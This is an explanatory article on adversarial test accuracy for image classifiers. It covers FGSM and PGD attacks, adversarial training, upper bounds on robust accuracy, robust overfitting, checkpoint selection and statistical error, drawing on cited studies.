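# Adversarial test accuracy: measuring robustness with the attack used in training

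## What is measured when a classifier is tested with the attack it was trained on?

Adversarial test accuracy is the share of held-out images, meaning images not used in training, that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered each one within a fixed limit. The attack searches for a small alteration, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. They use the measure mainly in experiments on adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has perturbed to mislead the current version of the model. After training, they commonly run the same kind of attack on the held-out images and record how many the model still labels correctly.

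The measured accuracy depends on which perturbations the attacker may use and on how well the particular attack searches them. A reader who confuses these two factors will overestimate what the result shows.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern looks like noise, but according to *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), noise in a random direction causes an error only a small fraction of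 the time, while errors are common in a direction calculated from the model.

### The threat model

Without a rule about what the attacker may change, the test would be trivial, since an attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such a rule a threat model and describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most experiments on image classifiers the goal is any wrong label at all. The attacker's knowledge is complete ("white-box"), which means that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them. As for capabilities, the attacker may replace an image x by any image x′ that satisfies

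‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, so all pixels may change at once, each independently by up to ε, the budget. The allowed images fill a box centred on x, called the ℓ∞ ball. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adds the condition that each pixel value stay between 0 and 1, so that the perturbed image is still a valid image. Other norms give regions of other shapes, and a model that withstands attacks under one norm may not withstand attacks under another.

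Researchers pick ε small enough that the true label should not change anywhere in the box. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A common choice for MNIST is 0.3, because its handwritten digits are nearly pure black and white and stay recognisable under much larger changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier no way to tell the classes apart.

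### FGSM and PGD

Finding a harmful point in the box is an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on an image x with true label y, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it, using the gradient ∇ₓL to find which direction to change each pixel.

Suppose for a moment that the loss were a linear function of the pixels inside the box. Each pixel would then contribute separately, and the best choice would be to raise a pixel by the full ε where its gradient is positive and to lower it by ε where the gradient is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced with the panda:

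x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

It costs a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure by which networks compute gradients. Real networks are only roughly linear, though, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the far side of the box. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient anew after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

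Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the box to the nearest point in it. For the ℓ∞ ball, this is clipping. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, a pixel that began at 100 and moved to 109 is clipped to 108. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss. The run often starts at a random point in the box instead of at x, and a researcher can restart it several times from different points and keep the most harmful result.

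An attack's effort is how hard it searches, which depends on its steps, step size, restarts and loss function. Effort is independent of the budget. With a budget of 8/255, an attack with a thousand steps searches the same box as an attack with one step, but more thoroughly.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors state the aim as a problem with two levels:

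minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss for the current weights. The trainer looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss low, which is the outer minimization. If the resulting value were near zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the model, at least on the images in the average.

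In each round of training, the program draws a batch of training images, runs the attack on them against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The last step needs justification because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum is the gradient of the loss at the maximising point. These conditions don't hold here, since neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the justification is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed training images fall steadily when they trained this way.

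Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already used a form of the method that needs less computation. Half of their loss came from clean images and half from FGSM images, which they regenerated as the weights changed. They also give an early example of testing a network with the attack used in training. A network trained on clean MNIST images had an error rate of 89.4% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, compared with 17.9% after training with FGSM. Adversarial test accuracy therefore rose from 10.6% to 82.1%.

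### Why the measured figure can only flatter

Ideally, a robustness test would measure how the model performs against every allowed perturbation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines the robust classification error of a classifier f as the probability, over images x with labels y, that some x′ in the allowed set around x has f(x′) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of images for which the model labels every point in the set correctly. Adversarial test accuracy checks only one point in the set for each image, the point where the attack ended.

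Write A(x) for that point. The projection guarantees that A(x) lies in the box around x. If the model labels the whole box correctly, then it labels A(x) correctly, so each image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards adversarial test accuracy. The converse does not hold, because the model may be right at A(x) and wrong somewhere else in the box. Over a whole test set it follows that

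adversarial test accuracy ≥ robust accuracy.

The difference is the overestimate. It is exactly the share of images that have a harmful perturbation which the attack missed.

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, even if the attack is weak, provided that the attack stays in the box and both figures refer to the same images and the same budget. An attack that returns every image unchanged meets these conditions, so clean accuracy is itself a crude upper bound. A stronger attack tightens the bound. Combining attacks can also tighten it, if an image counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this rule for what it calls ensemble accuracy.

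Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is impractical to compute exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the box around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners, plus all the points inside. Croce, Andriushchenko and their co-authors note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. Some techniques prove that a given box contains no adversarial example. They give lower bounds on robust accuracy, but these are often far below the true value, especially for models not designed with such proofs in mind. A failed attack does not prove that a box contains no adversarial example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that a stronger attack may still find one where a weaker attack failed.

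Accuracy on a random sample of clean images is an unbiased estimate. It may be too high or too low by chance, and a larger sample brings it closer to the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss measured under one attack is biased below the worst-case loss, which makes the model look safer than it is. A larger test set would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. They call the gap between the two losses the model's "obscurity" to the attack. The corresponding gap in accuracy is the amount by which the test overestimates worst-case accuracy.

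Nobody can compute the inner maximum in the training problem, so training uses a surrogate, the loss at the points the attack reaches. A test with the same attack measures that surrogate on new images, so it shows quite accurately how well the model does what it was actually trained to do. The test result alone isn't enough to determine whether the surrogate loss is low because there are few harmful perturbations or because the attack no longer finds them.

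Papers use different terms for accuracy measured under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and their co-authors call their measured result of 47% on CIFAR-10 "adversarial test accuracy", but many papers call the measured number "robust accuracy". For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples that the model classifies correctly under attack. Here, "adversarial test accuracy" means the measured number, and "robust accuracy" always means accuracy under every allowed perturbation.

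### A case where the attack is exact

For one family of models the gap vanishes, and the whole calculation fits on a few lines. A linear classifier with weights w assigns an image x to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of ⟨w,x⟩, the weighted sum of its pixel values. With the true label y written as +1 or −1, the quantity y⟨w,x⟩ is the margin, which is positive when the model is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y⟨w,δ⟩. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible drop comes from pushing every pixel by ε against its weight, δ = −εy · sign(w), and it amounts to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. So an image survives every allowed perturbation exactly when

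y⟨w,x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

A linear classifier for four-pixel images has weights w = (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5), so ‖w‖₁ = 3. The image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2) with label +1 has the margin 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation moves each pixel by 0.1 and gives (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3). This lowers the margin by 0.3 to −0.1 and flips the predicted label. Now suppose a test set contains four images with margins 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and every pixel is far enough from black and white to move by 0.1 in either direction.

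| Margin | ε = 0 (must exceed 0) | ε = 0.1 (must exceed 0.3) | ε = 0.2 (must exceed 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.5 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 0.2 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| −0.1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Robust accuracy | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in its single step, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. Adversarial test accuracy under FGSM therefore equals robust accuracy for such a model.

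Running the attack for even one step too few can make the measured accuracy higher than the robust accuracy. If the attacker has a budget of 0.1 but runs PGD from the unaltered image for one step of size 0.05, the margins fall by only 0.15, to 0.75, 0.35, 0.05 and −0.25. The measured accuracy is then 3/4, while the robust accuracy is 2/4. The model and the budget are unchanged, so the overestimate of 1/4 is due entirely to the attack, and a second step removes it.

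An image's label flips at a budget equal to its margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is 0.3, about 0.17 and about 0.07 for the three images that start out correct. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance from the nearest error is greater than ε, for any classifier, linear or not. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors list the average of that distance as another common definition of robustness. Robust accuracy discards some information, because an image whose distance is just above ε counts the same as one whose distance is far above it, but it can be compared directly with clean accuracy.

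A linear classifier also shows how small changes add up. If its weights have an average size m and the image has n pixels, changing each pixel by at most ε can lower the margin by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier, so the robust error was also 99%.

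### What "the same attack" means

Nobody has the exact answer for deep networks, and the details of the attack matter. "The same attack" means the same procedure. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and run the attack from scratch on each test image, using gradients from the finished model. The perturbations from training would be of no use, because the program computed them for different images and for weights the model no longer has.

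*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows how much this tailoring matters on CIFAR-10. The finished network's accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images, which is close to the clean accuracy of 87.3%. A separately trained copy differs from an earlier stage of the same model, but in both cases the perturbations are made for other weights and are therefore a much weaker test.

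Even when the attack is run afresh for the test, it may share all or only some of the training attack's settings. The norm and the budget define the set of allowed perturbations, so if either differs between training and testing, the test concerns a different threat model. The remaining settings control how the attack searches that set: the loss function it maximizes, the number and size of its steps, the number of restarts, and whether it starts at a random point. In the following results from Mądry and colleagues, the norm and the budget are always those used in training, and only the search varies.

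| Data and budget | Attack on the finished model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start (as in training) | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps (as in training) | 50.0% |
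| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The paper's best-known figures, over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, come from the harder runs. Using the training attack with exactly its training settings would have given figures about four percentage points higher on each dataset. All of these runs give valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the most informative. But a paper that says only "we evaluate with PGD" doesn't specify which settings it used.

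Some of the effect of the settings comes from how far the attack can move a pixel. On CIFAR-10 the training attack took seven steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, so no pixel could travel more than 14 in total, while the box of allowed perturbations is 16 wide. A run that starts at random near one face may therefore be unable to reach the opposite one, whereas 20 steps of 2 are more than enough to cross the box. More recent papers often tie the step size to the budget, so that for a given number of steps the ratio of total path to box width stays the same when the budget changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a step size of 2.5ε/T for T steps, so the total path is always 2.5ε, a little more than the width of the box. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses ε/10, so 20 steps add up to exactly the width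 and 100 steps to five times as much. Both papers state these numbers, which a reader needs to tell how close the test attack was to the training attack.

### Why PGD came to stand for all gradient attacks

Any attack yields only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors argued that a test with PGD is still good evidence of robustness. They took a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For any one image, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. This held for networks trained on clean images and for adversarially trained ones, though the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

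The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, in directions nearly at right angles, and the loss was lower along the line between any two of them. This suggests that the loss has many separate maxima of almost the same height. If so, it hardly matters which maximum a run reaches, and the authors conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the image would find a much higher one. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such "first-order" attack. They allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist, but said that gradient methods seem to have trouble finding them. As further support, they ran PGD with a different loss function, taken from an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 46.8% under this attack, close to the 45.8% under their own hardest attack.

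The argument is a good one, but its evidence is about losses, while accuracy depends on whether the labels are right. In the paper's own MNIST results, going from one start to twenty, with everything else fixed, lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. The extra starts therefore changed the outcome from a right label to a wrong one for nearly three test images in a hundred, however similar the final losses were. Near the boundary between two classes, a small rise in the loss is enough to do this. It is also unclear how much the 100,000 starts can show about other attacks, since they all use PGD. They show that PGD reaches similar losses from different starts. The experiment didn't test attacks that search in another way or without gradients, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks without gradients either. Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors, who include Mądry, later warned that using one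 attack for both training and testing is likely to overestimate robustness, even when that attack is thought to be the strongest available.

The accuracies of 2017 were a large advance. An MNIST network of the same design, trained on clean images, fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, and the researchers knew of no earlier network that had reached such levels against so broad a set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for ordinary training. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has since risen well past the 45.8% of 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026) draws ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, all at the budget of 8/255, and lists accuracies under attack from 43.21% for a 2020 baseline that takes little compute to train to 70.69% for a 2023 model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that 2023 model fifth and a deeper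 network by Bartoldson first. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. This is a stricter test than PGD alone, so the gain since 2017 is if anything larger than the difference between 45.8% and 70.69%.

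## Why must the images be unseen?

Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on attacked versions of particular images. A large network can achieve this by learning features that survive the attack in any picture of a frog, or by memorising each frog in the training set along with the box of allowed perturbations around it. Accuracy on the training images is high either way, so researchers need images not used in training to tell which happened.

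### Four accuracies and one gap

Every trained model has four accuracies. On unaltered images it has a clean training accuracy and a clean test accuracy. When researchers run an attack on both sets, they also get an adversarial training accuracy and an adversarial test accuracy. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between the two accuracies under attack:

gap = adversarial training accuracy − adversarial test accuracy.

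*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* defines the gap this way for a given attack, normally ten-step PGD. Both figures should come from the finished model, with the attack run afresh on each set. The accuracy in a training log is slightly different because the program records it for each batch while the weights are still changing.

Since the attack is the same on both sets, only the images differ. Adversarial accuracy is robust accuracy, R, plus the overestimate, O, so the gap splits into two parts:

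gap = (R_train − R_test) + (O_train − O_test).

If the attack misses the same share of images in both sets, the overestimates cancel. The gap then equals the robust accuracy that the model loses on new images, even though neither robust accuracy is known. For example, consider a model with 80% adversarial training accuracy and 75% adversarial test accuracy. If the attack misses nothing, the model's robust accuracies are 80% and 75%. If the attack misses 60% of the images in each set, they are 20% and 15%. The gap is five points in both cases, so it measures generalisation to new images, not to new attacks. However, the overestimates may not cancel, because the model trained against this attack only on the training images, and the attack may therefore miss more of them.

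A small gap doesn't imply a good model either. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is right on exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and 10% of its test images under any attack, so its gap is zero.

### CIFAR-10 and MNIST in 2018

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD and plotted three of the four accuracies during training, omitting clean training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network learned to label nearly all the training images correctly under attack, but its adversarial test accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower. That was still the best published result at the time. Clean test accuracy was about 87%. (The paper's text has "error" here instead of "accuracy", which would be hard to reconcile with 47% accuracy under attack.) Clean training accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it was at most about 13 points higher than clean test accuracy,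 and most of the overfitting appeared only under attack. On MNIST, the network reached around 90% under attack, with a small gap between training and test accuracy.

To explain how a model can generalise well on clean images and badly under attack, Schmidt and his co-authors analysed a problem simple enough for proofs. An "image" is a list of d numbers. The average image of one class is a vector θ, the average of the other is −θ, and every number carries random noise. They set the noise so that a linear classifier learned from a single labelled example has a clean error of at most 1%. Once ε is above a small threshold, a learner that averages examples needs a number proportional to ε²√d to bring its robust error that low. No other method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, the expected robust error of any method is close to one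 half, which is no better than guessing.

A linear classifier still labels an attacked image correctly when the image's margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, and this condition gives an intuition for the result. Weights learned from few examples are noisy. The noise from different pixels has different signs and largely cancels in the margin, so clean accuracy barely drops. It doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so the noise in every weight helps the attacker. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of √n, so the learner needs more examples as the number of pixels grows.

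A second model may explain why MNIST is easier. In this model every number is −1 or +1, like a pixel that is either black or white. A linear classifier still needs many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each number to −1 or +1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. In experiments that varied the size of the training set, a built-in thresholding layer helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

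The proofs show that a shortage of data alone can cause a large gap, but not that it accounts for the whole 50-point gap on CIFAR-10, where the images are not Gaussian and the classifier is not linear. Some of that gap depends on when training stops.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, researchers usually train a network for as long as they can, because longer training rarely lowers its test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide residual network and a budget of 8/255. The attack in both training and testing was PGD with ten steps of 2/255. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, to a tenth of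 its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

Shortly after the first drop, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% over the second half of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and her co-authors call this robust overfitting. Clean test error meanwhile improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the problem was not visible in the results on either the training images or the clean test images.

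The same thing happened on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. The accuracies below are 100% minus the errors in the paper. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and "final" is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best accuracy under PGD | Final accuracy under PGD | Drop in points |
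|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet result is the most dramatic but also the least clear. Rice and her co-authors continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%. Its final error under attack varied between epochs with a standard deviation of almost nine points. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because clean accuracy held steady while accuracy under attack fell. Under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel, the drops on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were smaller, between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

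The researchers then tested ways to reduce the overfitting. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and gave a lower peak accuracy under attack. Penalties on large weights and two forms of data augmentation, which alters or mixes the training images, helped to some extent, but none of them did better than early stopping when used alone to the end of training. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a large improvement. On a smaller network, this combination lowered the error under attack to 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for early stopping alone.

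Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, which penalises a network for predicting differently on an image and on its perturbed version, had a published error of 43.4% under 20-step PGD, and researchers regarded this as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. That figure came from an early point in training, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. They then stopped plain adversarial training early too, with the same type of network and the same attack, and got 42.3%, so the advantage of TRADES had come from the stopping point. They conclude that early stopping alone can match nearly all the gains reported for newer methods up to then.

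Adversarial training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, which sounds like robust overfitting but needs a different check. It occurs when a model trained with a weak attack such as FGSM learns to resist only that attack. A stronger attack reveals the failure, even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on new images.

### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test images

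Because accuracy under attack peaks and then falls during training, researchers save the weights after each epoch and keep the best checkpoint. If they pick the checkpoint with the highest adversarial test accuracy and report that same accuracy, the figure is biased upwards. Each measured accuracy is the checkpoint's true accuracy under the attack plus an error that depends on which images are in the test set. The highest of many measured values is likely to have a positive error.

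Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent. The highest measured accuracy among them will exceed 50% by about 0.8 points on average if the test set has 10,000 images, and by about 2.4 points if it has 1,000. In practice this bias is smaller, because checkpoints from one run succeed and fail on many of the same images.

A validation set removes the selection bias from the test accuracy. The researchers set aside some of the training images, attack them after every epoch and choose the checkpoint that does best on them. They need the attack at this stage because clean accuracy doesn't show when robust accuracy peaks. Then they attack the test images once, using only the chosen checkpoint. Its validation accuracy is still biased upward because the validation images were used to choose it. The test images had no influence on the choice, so their sampling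 error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. A validation set doesn't correct for perturbations that the attack missed, which inflate both validation and test accuracy.

Rice and her co-authors compared choosing a checkpoint on held-out images with choosing it on the test set. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network. The checkpoint chosen on the held-out images had an error of 46.9% on the attacked test set, against 46.7% for the one chosen on the test set itself. This difference of 0.2 points is only 20 images out of 10,000, so the bias here was minor compared with the eight points that separate a good stopping point from a bad one. It could still decide a comparison between two methods a few tenths of a point apart, and a small validation set is enough to avoid it.

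Recent work also uses validation under attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes early stopping on a validation set that the researchers attack with PGD at each epoch. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives results for both the checkpoint chosen on held-out images and the last checkpoint, so readers can see how much of a method's advantage comes from a higher peak and how much from a smaller decline afterwards.

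### Sampling error and variation between runs

Even a test set that had no part in any decision is only a sample. If a model has accuracy p under the attack on all images of the relevant kind, its measured accuracy on n random test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 points for 1,000 images. A 95% interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction, about one point with 10,000 images and three points with 1,000. A result from 1,000 images therefore can't settle a difference of one point, though researchers may want to attack only a subset of the test images because PGD takes a lot of compute. The drop of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be sampling error.

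Comparing two models on the same test images is more precise than these figures suggest, because images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 10,000 images, and their accuracies are nearly equal, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/10,000), or 0.3 points. With a separate test set for each model, it would be 0.7 points.

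Training is also random. A different random seed changes the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, which produces a different model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a fast method of adversarial training with an accuracy of 50.45% ± 0.20 on the full CIFAR-10 test set under AutoAttack. The 0.20 is the standard deviation over four training runs. All four models were tested on the same 10,000 images, so this spread measures how much the result varies between training runs and does not include the sampling error of 0.5 points that comes from the choice of test images.

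Averaging four training runs halves the error from the seeds, from 0.20 to 0.10 points, but barely changes the sampling error from the images. The new method leads two earlier fast methods, LIET and NuAT, by 0.46 and 0.35 points respectively. For a single pair of models that disagree on 10% of the images, a lead of that size would be between 1 and 1.5 standard errors, so it might not hold on new images.

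A reader also has to check what a "±" refers to. In the paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter, the final CIFAR-10 error is 51.4% ± 0.41, where 0.41 is the standard deviation over the last five epochs of training. It measures how steady the error was at the end of one run, but not how much the error would vary between seeds or samples of images.

### How large the gap is now

Robust overfitting still occurs in plain adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 47.8%, soon after the learning rate first dropped, and ended at 42.5%, a loss of 5.3 points. They list settings for the training attack but describe no separate test attack. Rice and her co-authors measured a peak of 53.3% under ten-step PGD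 with the same type of network, so the newer experiment probably used a stronger test attack. The two losses are therefore not strictly comparable.

The size of the loss depends on the training budget. Wei and colleagues found little robust overfitting at 2/255 and more as the budget rose to 8/255. At larger budgets the loss shrank again, to 4.6 points at 12/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255.

They suggest that the decline begins when the network stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help it recognise new images, but they also raise the score of the wrong class, and late in training the network can lower its training loss further by relying on features specific to one class. As evidence, they measured the similarity between the features used for different classes, which on their scale was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the peak of accuracy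 and 9.0 at the end. This similarity rises and falls with accuracy under attack on several datasets and network types. But that is a correlation, and their proof that shared features are lost first is for a linear model with six features.

Newer training methods have made the robust generalisation gap much smaller than the 50 points of 2018. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* lists gaps of 2.86 to 10.36 points for eight methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with ten-step PGD, which was also the training attack. The table compares the gap with training and test accuracy for three of these methods. CFA adjusts training for each class separately, AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, and HICAT, the paper's own method, tries to reduce the network's reliance on misleading backgrounds. Each training accuracy in the table is the sum of the other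 two columns.

| Method | Adversarial training accuracy | Adversarial test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 68.23% | 57.87% | 10.36 |
| AWP | 64.70% | 57.80% | 6.90 |
| HICAT | 64.73% | 61.87% | 2.86 |

CFA and AWP do equally well on new images, but CFA's gap is 3.5 points larger because it fits its training images more closely. HICAT and AWP fit their training images equally well, so the one with the smaller gap does better on new images. Ranking the methods by gap alone would wrongly place CFA below AWP, so the gap can help explain adversarial test accuracy but cannot replace it.

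The gap between adversarial training accuracy and adversarial test accuracy has narrowed since 2018, mainly because the newer networks fit their training images less closely. By the same sums, all eight networks have adversarial training accuracies between 64% and 68%, while the 2018 network fitted nearly its whole training set. Adversarial training accuracy fell by about 30 points, and adversarial test accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points, from 47% to between 56% and 62%. The comparison is rough because the networks and settings differ. The training schedule may have contributed to the smaller gap, since the eight networks trained for 100 epochs and the learning rate first dropped at epoch 80. That left only 20 epochs for robust overfitting to develop, compared with 100 in the 2020 experiment.

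Some recent methods are meant to prevent the decline after the peak. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares the best and final checkpoints under 20-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and claims that the difference is minimal for its own method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes a similar claim for BETA-AT, which trains with an attack that aims directly at a wrong label instead of a high loss. BETA-AT performed about as well as three established methods at the best checkpoint and was clearly better only at the last one. It would therefore add little adversarial test accuracy for an experimenter who already uses a validation set to stop early.

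## How is it used to compare experimental conditions?

Researchers mostly use adversarial test accuracy for comparisons. An experimenter changes one condition, such as the training method, the network or the training images, keeps the others fixed, and records accuracy under attack as the dependent measure. The comparison can be sound even if every value is too high, as long as they are all too high by about the same amount.

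Schmidt and colleagues used the measure this way to test whether robust learning needs more training images than ordinary learning. They expected it would, based on their analysis of a simplified problem in which two classes of "images" have averages θ and −θ and every pixel value includes random noise.

### The prediction about training-set size

They predict that the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d, where d is the number of pixel values. To see why, suppose that every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and that the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ. The learner flips the sign of the examples labelled −1 and averages all n examples to get its weights w. Each weight is then the matching entry of θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

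A new image has a margin of about d, because the correct part of each weight contributes 1 on average and the noise mostly cancels. To survive every allowed perturbation, the image needs a margin above ε‖w‖₁. With few examples the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute size is about 0.8σ/√n. The condition becomes

d > ε · d · 0.8σ/√n, which means n > 0.64 ε²σ².

One example is enough for clean accuracy as long as the margin varies by much less than d from image to image. With one example and strong noise, the margin's standard deviation is about σ²√d, so σ² can be as large as a fixed fraction of √d. At that noise level, robustness requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

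Grey images of 400 × 400 pixels, for instance, have d = 160,000. If σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the typical margin is 160,000 for any number of examples.

| Training examples | Standard deviation of the margin | Margin needed under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,200 | 641,500 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 9 | 13,900 | 222,300 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 10,800 | 172,200 | over 99.9% | about 13% |
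| 25 | 8,900 | 143,300 | over 99.9% | about 97% |
| 36 | 7,800 | 125,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

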